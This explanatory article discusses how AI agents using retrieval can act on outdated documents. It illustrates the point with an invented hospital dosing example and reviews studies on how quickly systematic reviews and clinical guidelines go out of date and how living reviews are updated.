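# How AI agents should handle retrieved knowledge that may be out of date

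## What does it mean for knowledge an agent retrieves to be out of date?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or changing a file, rather than only answering questions. Many agents work from material they look up during a task, such as a company's internal pages, a medical guideline, the manual for a software library, or notes they saved last month. Engineers call this process retrieval. Software fetches the material and gives it to the model as evidence. A retrieved document is out of date, or stale, if it was correct when written but current evidence, or the current authoritative source, no longer supports it.

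Retrieval became popular partly because a language model's own knowledge goes out of date. The model is trained on text that ends on some date, and it has no later information unless someone supplies it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out on September 1, 2026 with training data that ends in June of that year, and the gap between its data and the present widens for as long as people use it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) paired a model with a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. Their system turns a question into a list of numbers, compares it with a similar list for every passage, and gives the model the handful of passages that match best, along with the question. People can update such a system by replacing the index, without changing the model.

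Lewis and colleagues tested how the date of a retrieval system's index affects its answers, using 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When asked about the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index, it got 4% right. They presented the result as an advantage of retrieval, which it is, but the 4% also means that such a system is about as current as its index, which somebody has to keep up to date.

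Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found that a document that was once valid but is now out of date can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it gets right without any document. This happened in every model and subject area they tested, and it requires no attacker or forged text. Ordinary search does little to prevent it, because search ranks documents by topic. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well, so search may well return the old one first.

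In March 2026, Amazon wrote that one of several recent outages on its retail site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The AI's share of the blame is disputed. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was meant for. Amazon says the cause had nothing to do with AI and that its systems let one team's error spread too far. The engineer could in principle have doubted the advice before acting on it, but when an agent has permission to act, there may be no person to question outdated information before it is used.

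### A withdrawn dosing rule

In an invented example, a hospital lets an agent renew routine drug orders. In January 2024, the hospital adopted a protocol of 20 mg a day of a certain painkiller for all adults, which was right given the evidence at the time. In October 2025, a new trial found kidney damage at this dose in patients over 75, and on March 2, 2026, the hospital withdrew the protocol and set a dose of 10 mg a day for that age group. On June 10, a renewal request arrives for a patient aged 81. The agent searches the hospital's documents for the drug's name and the adult dose. Both protocols are still in the store, but the old one scores slightly higher in the search, so the agent orders 20 mg.

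The page was genuine and the agent read it correctly, but the page was out of date by then. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) offers useful terms for this. A source record is an archived document that nobody alters. A memory is a short statement derived from a source record, and a provenance link is the historical fact that the memory came from that record. Supersession occurs when a newer record later gains authority on the same question and becomes the current record. The memory is stale when the current record withdraws what the memory states.

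On this definition, whether a memory is stale depends on how it compares with the current record, and its provenance link stays correct either way. Suppose an agent saved the note "adult dose 20 mg, from the protocol of January 2024". After March 2026 the note's reference is still accurate, because the note did come from that protocol. An agent can therefore know where a belief came from without knowing whether it is still true.

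### Where a dosing rule comes from

A hospital protocol usually draws on individual studies indirectly, through systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question by a stated method. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) calls the result a snapshot of knowledge as of the latest search for studies. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care, normally based on systematic reviews, and a hospital turns those recommendations into local rules.

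Most guideline panels now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure one can be that a treatment's true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Certainty is usually graded high, moderate, low or very low. A recommendation for or against a treatment is either strong or conditional (also called weak). According to the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), review authors stop after rating the evidence, while guideline panels go on to consider the balance of benefits and harms, patients' values and costs.

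A recommendation can be weak even when the evidence behind it is of high quality. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer that surgeons cannot remove. Several randomised trials compared chemotherapy plus radiotherapy with radiotherapy alone, and they provided high-quality evidence that the combination lengthens life. But the average gain was a few months, and the chemotherapy brought its own harms and burdens, so a panel might reasonably make only a weak recommendation. However, Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advises making strong recommendations only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate, except in special circumstances.

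An agent that reads "strong recommendation, high certainty" learns how strong the case was when it was rated, not whether the source is still current. New studies are less likely to overturn a high-certainty finding, but the rating covers only the studies found by the last search, so it can't reflect later trials. A recommendation can also go out of date while its evidence stands, for instance because a rival treatment becomes much cheaper.

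### Five conditions that look alike

An agent that finds something amiss with a source may be facing any of five situations, and they call for different responses.

| Condition | In the dosing case | What the agent should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | 20 mg was right in January 2024; a later trial changed the answer | Do not act on it today; look for the current rule. It remains good evidence of what the rule was in 2024 |
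| Wrong from the start | Someone typed 200 mg instead of 20 mg | Do not rely on it for any date, and look again at past orders that used it |
| Retracted | A journal retracts a trial behind the rule because its findings are unreliable | Stop counting the trial as support, then check whether the rule stands without it |
| Superseded | The hospital issues a new edition of the protocol | Open the new edition; the dose may or may not have changed |
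| Valid but not applicable | The rule holds for adults and the patient is a child | Leave the source alone and find one that covers this patient |

The difference between information that is out of date and information that was wrong from the start matters most when someone reviews a past decision. Ahmed and colleagues give each piece of evidence a period during which it is valid, so the same text can be right for one date and wrong for another. A typing error has no such period because it was never right. One of their examples is *Chevron*, a ruling that told courts for four decades to defer to federal agencies, until the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A legal memo from 2019 that relies on *Chevron* was sound when it was written, and an agent auditing a decision from 2019 should apply the law of that year.

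Retraction is closer to "wrong from the start" than to "out of date". A workflow in Science Editor, based on guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, reserves retraction for cases such as clear evidence that findings are unreliable or misrepresented; a small error that leaves the conclusions intact calls for a correction. A retraction removes support for a claim but does not show that the opposite is true. It also does not necessarily invalidate work that relied on the study. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, matches retracted studies to its reviews and warns that judging whether a review's findings still hold without them "is not a simple process". In Cochrane's handbook, *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) tells review authors to remove data that appear incorrect or fabricated and to check other eligible studies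 by the same researchers.

A review labelled "withdrawn" has not necessarily been retracted. Before July 2019, Cochrane also withdrew reviews for innocent reasons, such as being superseded by another review. Buciek, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *The historical group of withdrawn Cochrane reviews*, argued that readers should distinguish these from retracted papers. An agent that treats every "withdrawn" label as a retraction will group honest older reviews with fraudulent work.

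When a newer document supersedes an older one, the older one loses its authority, but its content may still be correct. The editors of the *GRADE Handbook* are replacing it with a new GRADE Book one chapter at a time, and they label each old chapter as superseded once its replacement appears. Cochrane expects them to finish by the end of 2026. The old overview chapter, which separates certainty of evidence from strength of recommendations, already carries the label. Guyatt's 2025 article keeps the same separation, so the old chapter is still right on this point. Until the replacement is complete, an agent needs to know which chapter a passage came from, because only some chapters have been superseded.

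Conversely, a rule can fall behind the evidence while it is still in force. This was true of the invented hospital's 20 mg rule between October 2025 and March 2026, when nothing had yet replaced it. An agent that notices such a conflict should tell someone with clinical responsibility, not choose a dose itself.

### The dates on a source

A single date may not settle whether a source is out of date, because a source can have several. For a review or guideline, the search date is the last day its authors looked for new studies. The publication date comes later, sometimes much later. Cumpston and Flemyng ask that the search for an updated review fall within 12 months of its publication, so a review published today may contain nothing from the past year. The effective date is the day a rule begins to apply. The date of supersession is the day a newer source replaced the older one.

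Publication dates mislead most easily, because a publisher can update one without anyone looking for new evidence. A dispute over a Cochrane review on chronic fatigue syndrome is partly about this. According to The Medical Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*, members of an advisory group wrote in an open letter that they had advised Cochrane to mark the review as out of date, but Cochrane reissued it in December with the date 2024. This is the critics' account, but an agent that sorted by publication date would have taken the reissue for new knowledge.

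The search date is more informative about the evidence, and Cochrane reviews state it, but a review with an old search date is not necessarily stale. Garner and colleagues mention a 2001 review of a low-osmolarity rehydration solution for children with diarrhoea. The World Health Organization recommended the new formula based on that review, and the world adopted it. The question is no longer open, so the review does not need updating.

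A document may take effect well after it is published. If a hospital publishes a protocol in May that applies from July, the newest document in the store is the wrong one to follow in June. The date on which a document was superseded comes closest to showing whether it is out of date, but the copy an agent retrieves usually lacks it. The January 2024 protocol, for example, could not have included the date on which the hospital would replace it. That date appears in the new protocol or in a register, so an agent that reads only the old protocol will miss it. If the register shows no such date either, the rule may still hold, or nobody may have updated the register.

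### Survival, median and hazard

A source's date tells us its age, but to estimate the chance that it is still correct, we also need to know how long similar sources have stayed correct. Researchers estimate this with methods borrowed from medical studies of how long patients survive.

Imagine 100 documents that all start on the same day, and a team that checks every year which of them still hold. In the first year 10 go out of date, which leaves 90. In the second year a tenth of those 90 go, which leaves 81. If the same fraction goes every year, the counts run on through 73, 66, 59 and 53 to 48 after seven years. The survival curve, S(t), is the share still valid at age t, so here S(2) = 0.81. Median survival is the age at which half are left, in this case between six and seven years. (For real systematic reviews, Cumpston and Flemyng quote a median of 5.5 years from one study.)

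The hazard is the rate at which documents that are still valid go out of date. It differs from the number lost each year. The imaginary group loses ten documents in its first year and only about five in its seventh, but the hazard is the same throughout, because fewer documents remain to be lost. In symbols, the hazard at age t is −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which the curve falls divided by its height. If the hazard is a constant h, and every document is valid at the start, then

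S(t) = exp(−ht).

The half-life is the time at which S(t) equals one half, which is ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 / h. For the imaginary documents, exp(−h) = 0.9, so h is about 0.105 per year and the half-life is about 6.6 years.

A constant hazard implies that a document's age stops mattering once someone has confirmed that it still holds. A ten-year-old document that passed a check today has the same 90% chance of lasting another year as a new one. For real documents, the hazard may change over time. Garner and colleagues note that many studies may appear in quick succession soon after a treatment is introduced, which would make the hazard high at first and lower later. For a software manual, the hazard may be close to zero until the next release and then jump. Two groups of documents can have the same median lifetime of 6.6 years even if one loses a tenth of its remaining documents every year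 and the other loses almost none until year six and nearly all in year seven. At age two, a document from the second group deserves much more trust than one from the first.

The estimate also depends on the date from which age is counted. Suppose the imaginary hazard applies to the painkiller protocol, and the review behind it had a search date of February 2023. The chance that the protocol no longer held by June 10, 2026 is 1 − S(2.4), or about 22%, if age is counted from January 2024, when the hospital adopted it, and about 30% if age is counted from the search date. Both figures describe documents of that age in general. The hospital's list of current protocols would have shown that this protocol had been out of force since March 2.

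## How quickly do systematic reviews and clinical guidelines go out of date?

The median of 5.5 years that Cochrane's handbook quotes for systematic reviews comes from *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007). Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each review assessed a specific drug, device or procedure and included only controlled trials that assigned patients at random or nearly so. The median review combined 13 trials. The reviews were high-quality and directly relevant to clinical practice, so the figure may not hold for weaker ones.

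The team checked whether each review had a "signal" that it needed updating, not whether it had become wrong. One signal was a new trial that, when added to the pooled data, made a statistically significant result non-significant or the reverse. Another was a change of at least half in the size of the effect. Both counted only if the result concerned deaths or one of the review's main outcomes. The team also counted a signal if newer sources described the treatment's effectiveness very differently, reported a new harm, or added a caveat that would affect a doctor's decision. By this standard, 57 of the 100 reviews had a signal, and the median time to the first one was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years).

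Many signals came much earlier than the 5.5-year median. Within one year of publication 15% of the reviews had one, and within two years 23% did. For 7%, the signal had already occurred by the day the review came out. The shares are lower when counted from the end of the literature search, at 4% within one year and 11% within two, because the search comes before publication. The median gap between the last search and the review's appearance in the index was 1.4 years, so a review one year past publication was often more than two years past its search. The 5.5-year median runs from publication, so an agent that counted it from the search date would overestimate the chance that the review had gone out of date.

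Cardiovascular reviews went out of date faster than others. Shojania and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 2.70, which means that among reviews of the same age that had not yet had a signal that they needed updating, a cardiovascular review was 2.7 times as likely to get one as a review in another field. The ratio was 2.15 for reviews with heterogeneity, where the original trials disagreed by more than chance would explain. Both estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for the first runs from 1.36 to 5.34), and no feature of the original reviews reliably predicted which ones would get a signal within two years. A review's subject can therefore help an agent decide how long to trust it, but can't identify the quarter or so of reviews that get a signal that early.

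### Whole guidelines

The oldest estimate for guidelines comes from Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*. They examined 17 guidelines that a US government agency had issued and still circulated. They wrote to the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. They concluded that 7 guidelines needed a major update, 6 needed a minor one and 3 were still valid, but could not decide about the last. A tenth of the guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years, and half after 5.8 years.

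Shekelle and colleagues advised reassessing guidelines every three years. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, they based this on the lower confidence limit, 2.6 years, for the age at which one guideline in ten is out of date. Guideline programmes later adopted review intervals of three to five years, largely on the evidence of these 17 documents.

Later figures from England are similar. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the country's health service. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survival analysis in which the median life of a NICE guideline was 60 months, and about 86% were still up to date three years after publication.

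Both sets of guidelines went out of date slowly at first and then faster. The US guidelines went out of date at about 3% a year up to the age of 3.6 years, and then at about 23% a year until half were out of date. For NICE, the corresponding rates are about 5% and 24%. A constant hazard fits these numbers badly, because it would put a tenth of the US guidelines out of date in under eleven months. The reviews went out of date at roughly 9% to 12% a year throughout, excluding the 7% that were already out of date at publication.

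One possible explanation is that people call a guideline out of date only when enough of its contents have changed, which takes time. Another is that NICE assessed its guidelines three years after publication, and an organisation that checks guidelines at a fixed age will tend to find problems at that age. The published summaries don't show which matters more.

### Single recommendations

An agent usually retrieves a passage rather than a whole guideline, and that passage may contain only one recommendation, so the agent needs to know how long single recommendations last. Researchers in Spain measured this with 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity. They repeated the original literature searches, retrieved 39,136 references, and asked clinicians and a methodologist to decide which of the new studies could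 trigger an update. They considered a recommendation out of date when the first such study appeared, and counted its age from the original search.

After one year, 92.0% of the recommendations were still valid, falling to 85.7% after two years, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The proportion of still-valid recommendations that went out of date each year fell from 8% in the first year to about 4% in the fourth, the opposite of the pattern for whole guidelines. But only 25 recommendations went out of date, roughly nine in the first year and four in the last, so this fall may be due to chance.

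A guideline with many recommendations will contain an outdated one long before most of its recommendations are outdated. Suppose a guideline has n recommendations, each still valid at age t with probability S(t), and suppose they go out of date independently. The chance that all of them still hold is

S(t)ⁿ.

With the Spanish figures, the chance that all of a guideline's ten recommendations still hold after one year is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 43%. After three years it is about 13%. The four Spanish guidelines made 249 recommendations, an average of 62 each, and the chance that all 62 still hold after a year is below 1%. Hazard rates add, so if each of ten recommendations has a constant hazard and a half-life of ten years, the complete set has a half-life of one year.

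Real recommendations aren't independent, because one large trial can affect several at once. If all the recommendations in a guideline went out of date together, the guideline would last as long as any one of them, and 81.3% of guidelines would be fully valid after three years. The real percentage should lie between that and the much lower figure for independent recommendations. But 86% of NICE guidelines were still up to date at three years, which is above the upper limit. NICE's topics may have changed more slowly than the Spanish ones. More likely, the people who judged whole guidelines still called them valid when a few recommendations were outdated.

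A system that stores one status for a whole document can mislabel individual recommendations, because a guideline marked "current" can contain a dose that nobody should use any more, and most of the advice in a guideline marked "out of date" still holds.

### Strong recommendations and their evidence

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive editions of 11 US cardiology guidelines. They started with 619 recommendations, all in the strongest class, meaning that doctors should give the treatment or perform the procedure. In the next edition of each guideline, the panels kept 80.0% of these recommendations, weakened or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%.

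Panels were more likely to keep recommendations that had better evidence. They kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised studies, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. The American College of Cardiology reports in *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* that 448 recommendations had a known level of evidence. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of a recommendation being dropped or weakened were about three times as high if it was based on opinion as if it was based on several randomised studies.

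Recommendations based on expert opinion, the less durable kind, are also the more common kind. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with nearly 11,000 recommendations. Of these recommendations, 46.0% were based on expert opinion and only 14.1% had the highest level of evidence. An agent that sees "strong recommendation" in a cardiology guideline should therefore also check the level of evidence.

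These results call for caution for two reasons. The share of recommendations that survived ranged from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular document. (The lowest figure would fit 2 recommendations out of 13.) Omissions are also ambiguous, because a panel may drop a recommendation it no longer believes or one so widely followed that it isn't worth printing. The Spanish researchers, who looked for new studies instead of changed text, found that a recommendation's need for an update was linked to how much new research had appeared on the question, but not to the recommendation's strength.

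### Guidelines in a pandemic

The largest dataset on how long individual recommendations last comes from COVID-19, where research moved exceptionally fast. NICE ran its COVID-19 guidelines as living guidelines, searching for new evidence every week and revising them as soon as it found something important. McFarlane and colleagues, who work at NICE, tracked 1,182 recommendations from 26 of these guidelines between March 2020 and August 2022. Recommendations lasted a median of 739 days, or about two years. The median was 335 days for recommendations about drugs and 775 days for those about other treatments, such as breathing support and rehabilitation.

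White, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Living methods for living guidelines*, describe an Australian national taskforce that searched the literature daily and made over 130 updates in three years to a set of more than 200 recommendations.

The 739-day figure counts both minor and major updates as the end of a recommendation. NICE's staff recorded a minor update when they changed a link, clarified some wording or referred to a new national policy, and a major update when they did a new evidence review or withdrew the recommendation. Minor updates came after a median of 100 days, often because a user had written in about newly published text. A major update could leave the advice unchanged if the new evidence review confirmed it. Each revised version also entered the data as a new recommendation, so text that NICE edited three times added three short lifespans to the data.

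Withdrawals also affected the result. Over half of the recommendations were about service delivery, meaning how hospitals and clinics should organise care during the pandemic, and McFarlane and colleagues note that these were often withdrawn. Median survival across all recommendations was 739 days and the 75th percentile was 781, so a quarter of them ended at ages within six weeks of each other. For non-drug treatments, the two percentiles fall on the same day. This clustering suggests that NICE retired recommendations in batches. If so, the overall median partly reflects when NICE ended its emergency guidance, and the 335 days for drugs is a better guide to how fast the evidence was changing.

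In these guidelines, recommendations with quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on consensus. In US cardiology, recommendations with quantitative evidence lasted longer. A likely reason is that several completed trials can settle a question in an established field. In 2020, if a COVID-19 drug had been tested in trials, more trials were probably coming, while few people were running trials of how to arrange a clinic. A recommendation based on trials can therefore last a long or a short time, depending on whether the research is finished.

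The studies up to this point differ in what they followed and in what they counted as the end of validity:

| What researchers followed | What counted as the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 systematic reviews, from publication | A signal for updating | Half by 5.5 years |
| 17 US guidelines | Need for an update, from new evidence and expert judgement | Half by 5.8 years |
| NICE guidelines, from publication | Guideline no longer up to date | Half by 5 years |
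| 113 Spanish recommendations, from the literature search | First new study that could trigger an update | 22% by 4 years |
| 619 strong US cardiology recommendations, from one edition to the next | Panel weakened, reversed or omitted it | 20% by the next edition |
| 1,182 NICE COVID-19 recommendations, from publication | Any update or withdrawal, including editorial changes | Half by 2 years |

An average of these figures would have no clear meaning because they measure different things. For example, the Spanish 22% is the share of recommendations with relevant new evidence after four years, while the cardiology 20% is the share that a panel changed or dropped over a longer and varying interval. Someone choosing a figure for an agent should start from the kind of text the agent retrieves and the kind of change that would alter its action. Any later estimate of the probability that a particular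 document is out of date depends on this choice.

### The delay between search and publication

The literature search behind a systematic review is already some months old when the review is published. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* (Beller, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined a random sample of 300 reviews published in major clinical journals from 2009 to 2011. The median time from the last search to publication was 8.0 months. Around a tenth took more than 18 months, and the slowest took almost four years.

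The search date appeared in the full text of 90% of these reviews but in the abstract of only 47%. An agent that retrieves only abstracts, which are free and easy to search, will therefore have no search date for about half of the reviews it finds.

Delays are longer at the Campbell Collaboration, which produces reviews on social policy. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* gives a median of 20 months. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals* that Cochrane allows up to 12 months between search and publication but prefers six or less. They call the existing data on these delays largely outdated and plan to measure them for reviews from 2023 to 2025. Until someone does, it isn't clear whether publishing has become faster since Beller's sample.

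Even reviews that were meant to be updated quickly fell behind. Cochrane published 25 living reviews on COVID-19 during the pandemic. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that the median time from search to publication was 152 days, and that 13 of the 25 had received no updates by June 2023. De Silva and colleagues also compared 16 of the reviews with a list of randomised trials that an Australian team maintained. The reviews had taken account of 118 relevant trials and missed 119. More than half of the missing trials came out after the latest version of the review. Nearly all the others, with over 14,000 participants, came out while the review was waiting for publication.

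The interviewed review authors believed that their conclusions still held. They may well have been right, but readers couldn't tell, because all but one of the reviews still in living mode had no way to show evidence found after publication. An agent should check the date of the last search before giving a review extra trust because its title includes the word "living".

Guidelines add a further delay because panels have to wait for reviews to be published. *The Utilization of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses in Stroke Guidelines* reports that the newest review cited in a stroke guideline was typically two years older than the guideline, and the oldest was eight years older. If the newest review also had a typical eight-month gap between search and publication, its evidence was over two and a half years old when the guideline appeared. A hospital that then writes its own protocol adds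 more time.

### What an update signal means

All of these survival curves depend on someone deciding that a new study matters, and experts disagree about that. In the Spanish project, two clinicians and a methodologist assessed each of the 668 new studies that bore on the 113 recommendations. Agreement between the clinicians and the methodologist, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences in online meetings and ended up with 69 studies that could trigger an update. Another group assessing the same studies could have produced a noticeably different curve.

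Experts whom the researchers had consulted before the search knew of relevant new studies for 56% of the 249 recommendations in the guidelines, but thought that only 27% needed an update. They also named 21 relevant studies that the search had missed, despite its 39,136 references. So even experts and plenty of time do not provide a perfect standard for "out of date" against which to check an agent's judgement.

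Most of the studies that could trigger an update would not have changed what a doctor did. Two thirds of them altered the quality of the evidence, which can rise or fall while the advice stays the same. Only one of the 113 recommendations, on drug treatment for depression, changed direction. If "out of date" means that a doctor should now do the opposite, under 1% of the recommendations were out of date after about four years, rather than 22%. Other changes fall between these extremes and affect the dose, the group of patients or the strength of the advice. For an agent that places orders, a changed dose can matter as much as a reversal.

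*Investing in updating* (French, McDonald et al., 2005) compared the reviews in Cochrane's database in 1998 with their versions four years later. Authors had updated 254 of them, and the conclusions changed in substance in 23 (9%). These data allow a rough test of one signal that Shojania and colleagues used, a change in statistical significance. Among 119 reviews with new trials and comparable data, the main result gained or lost significance in 11, but the authors changed their conclusions in only 4 of those.

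The signal also missed 10 reviews whose conclusions changed without any change in the significance of the main result, usually because of a different outcome. A system that monitored only the main result would have raised 7 alarms that led to no new conclusion and missed 10 of the 14 conclusions that did change. Shojania's definition was broader and would have covered some of the 10, since it included deaths and new harms.

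Outright reversals of guideline advice seem to be rare. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, reviewed three decades of guidelines from 20 medical societies and identified 129 topics with more than one edition. They found 11 reversals, counting only cases where a society advised against something it had once recommended and offered no replacement. They don't report the total number of recommendations, so we can't calculate a rate, but each guideline would normally contain many.

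In some of those 11 cases, the old advice could have harmed patients. In 2010 a European society considered early treatment with thiopurines, a group of immune-suppressing drugs, suitable for some patients with Crohn's disease. A later trial found that one of these drugs did no better than a placebo at keeping newly diagnosed patients in remission and caused more adverse events. In 2016 the society advised against early use. In another case, a US society suggested a heart catheter for certain patients with liver failure and later said that they rarely needed one. It cited no studies either time, so searching for new trials would not have predicted the change.

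An update signal is a reason to recheck a source, but it is only weak evidence that acting on the source would do harm. The harm depends on what changed. A slightly less certain benefit and a newly discovered danger count as the same event in a survival curve, so an agent cannot judge how risky an old document is from the curve's height alone.

An agent also can't infer much from a source's lack of revisions. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated. For the rest, the median interval between versions was 57.2 months. Some of the reviews that were never updated are surely out of date, but for others no important new study has appeared, and the publication record looks the same in both cases.

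There is little evidence that authors first update the reviews that most need it. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 until June 2017. Authors updated 43% of them. Of the 204 updates with a pooled result for a main outcome, 8 reported a changed conclusion. The median time to update was 25 months for reviews with a relevant new trial in their first year and 34 months for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The median was 48 months for the 8 reviews whose conclusions changed, compared with 33 months for those whose conclusions stayed the same.

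## How do living reviews detect new evidence and decide when to revise?

Cochrane originally meant to update every review whenever new evidence appeared. As Garner and colleagues recount, it later aimed for every two years, then dropped the fixed schedule and updated reviews according to need and priority. Living reviews are an attempt to meet the original aim for a small number of questions. Reviewers keep searching after publication, and they state in advance how often they will search and what will make them revise. The methods for appraising and combining studies stay the same, and a review can move in and out of living mode.

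### Which questions qualify

Cochrane's guidance (2019) sets three conditions that a question must meet to qualify for a living review. The question must be a priority for people who make health decisions, the existing evidence must leave important uncertainty, and researchers must be likely to produce studies that could change the conclusions. *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) from the Australian Living Evidence Consortium sets similar conditions. Using statins to prevent cardiovascular disease is an important topic, but it would probably not qualify because the evidence is already solid. Many questions about rare diseases do not qualify because few new trials are coming.

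The team also needs enough people for work that has no end date. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* cites an evaluation of early living reviews, in which authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month and screened between 3 and 300 records. A team can't easily predict where in those ranges it will fall.

### The monthly cycle

A living review starts from an ordinary review with an up-to-date search. Cochrane then expects the team to search the main databases and trial registries every month, and slower sources such as regulators' websites every three or six months. Software can remove duplicates, and a classifier that recognises randomised trials can cut the number of records to read by around 30%. People screen the rest and log a decision for each one.

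Guidelines can follow a slower schedule. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's working standard is to search for evidence every three months and review recommendations every six. Schedules can also differ between recommendations in the same guideline. Australia's COVID-19 team, for example, later moved its less urgent topics from daily to weekly searches. The stroke team searches monthly but convenes its panels only every six months, unless it finds a critical study.

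In a Cochrane living review, each monthly search has one of three outcomes:

| Result of the search | What the team does | What readers find in the status notice |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | Leaves the review alone | Date of the latest search; conclusions up to date |
| New studies that are unlikely to change the findings | Keeps them for a later version, if the editors agree | Date of the search and number of waiting studies; conclusions up to date |
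| New studies that are likely to change the findings | Starts a full update and keeps searching | Date of the search, the new studies, and the month when the update is due |

The notice is in a "What's New" table, which editors can change without republishing the review. They move old entries to a history section, so readers can work out what the team knew in any given month. Because searches continue during a revision, a new version may already be out of date when it is published. In one of Cochrane's model notices, the update due in July covers searches up to April, and two studies found by late June will be included in the following version.

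### When to revise

Deciding whether a new study is "likely to change the findings" is the difficult part. Cochrane lets authors either predict the effect of a new study or add its data and rerun the analysis. It offers no numerical threshold, because nobody has established one. It suggests looking for a change in the certainty of the evidence or the direction of the effect, a serious new harm, or a treatment or group of patients that the review did not cover. Teams that expect many new studies can update on a fixed schedule instead. The busiest of Cochrane's pilot reviews did so every four months.

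The Australian consortium describes more specific triggers for guidelines. A panel might wait to revise until the new studies include a certain number of participants, or until the certainty of the evidence rises from low to moderate. It could also set the smallest benefit that would change its advice, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and revise when the estimate reaches that figure. If the confidence interval used to straddle the panel's threshold and a new study moves it entirely to one side, that can also trigger a revision, even if the central estimate barely changes.

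Panels should agree on these rules before they see the studies. Otherwise they could rush to include the results they like and delay the rest. Any such rule also creates a backlog of studies that were individually too small to trigger a revision, so the consortium wants a timetable for clearing it.

Changes other than new trial results can also trigger a revision. A drug's price may fall when its patent ends, or a treatment may become easier to get in rural areas, and either can change a recommendation even if the evidence on benefits and harms stays the same. NICE also edited its COVID-19 guidelines when national policy changed. A system that monitors only research databases would miss these changes.

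### Testing again after every study

Frequent updating makes a living review more likely to report an effect that doesn't exist. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. A single test of a useless treatment therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows as a living review repeats the test.

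Suppose the data arrive in equal batches, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the standardised results of each batch, which average zero with a standard deviation of 1 if the treatment has no effect. After k batches the pooled result is

Zₖ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / √k,

and the authors call it significant if it lies above 1.96 or below −1.96. Each Zₖ taken alone has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them has done so is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. (Ten independent tests would give 40%, but these tests overlap, since each one reuses the earlier data.)

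Statisticians can correct for repeated analyses by requiring stronger evidence each time. Cochrane's handbook discourages these corrections for updated reviews, except where researchers planned a series of studies together from the start, and the Australian consortium notes that experts disagree about them. One argument against correcting is that review authors don't control when trials finish, so they can't plan for a fixed number of analyses.

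Leaving the results uncorrected seems reasonable if readers consider the size of the effect and its confidence interval. It is riskier for an agent that changes its behaviour the first time a result becomes significant, because the result may have crossed the threshold by chance. A newly significant result is a good reason to look more closely before switching treatments.

### Checking a review without redoing it

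Most reviews never become living reviews, so their publishers need a way to tell, without much work, which ones need a full update. Researchers at the University of Ottawa and at RAND, a US research organisation, each developed a method for this.

The Ottawa method looks for signals like those in the 2007 survival study of 100 reviews. The two numerical signals are a change in statistical significance and a change of at least 50% in effect size. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) also lists signals that need a reader's judgement. The most serious are findings opposite to the review's, evidence of substantial harm, and a clearly better treatment. These must come from a "pivotal" trial, or from a newer review or guideline that includes at least one new trial. A trial originally counted as pivotal if it appeared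 in one of five leading general medical journals or was at least three times as large as the largest trial in the review. Less serious signals include a finding that the treatment has wider uses.

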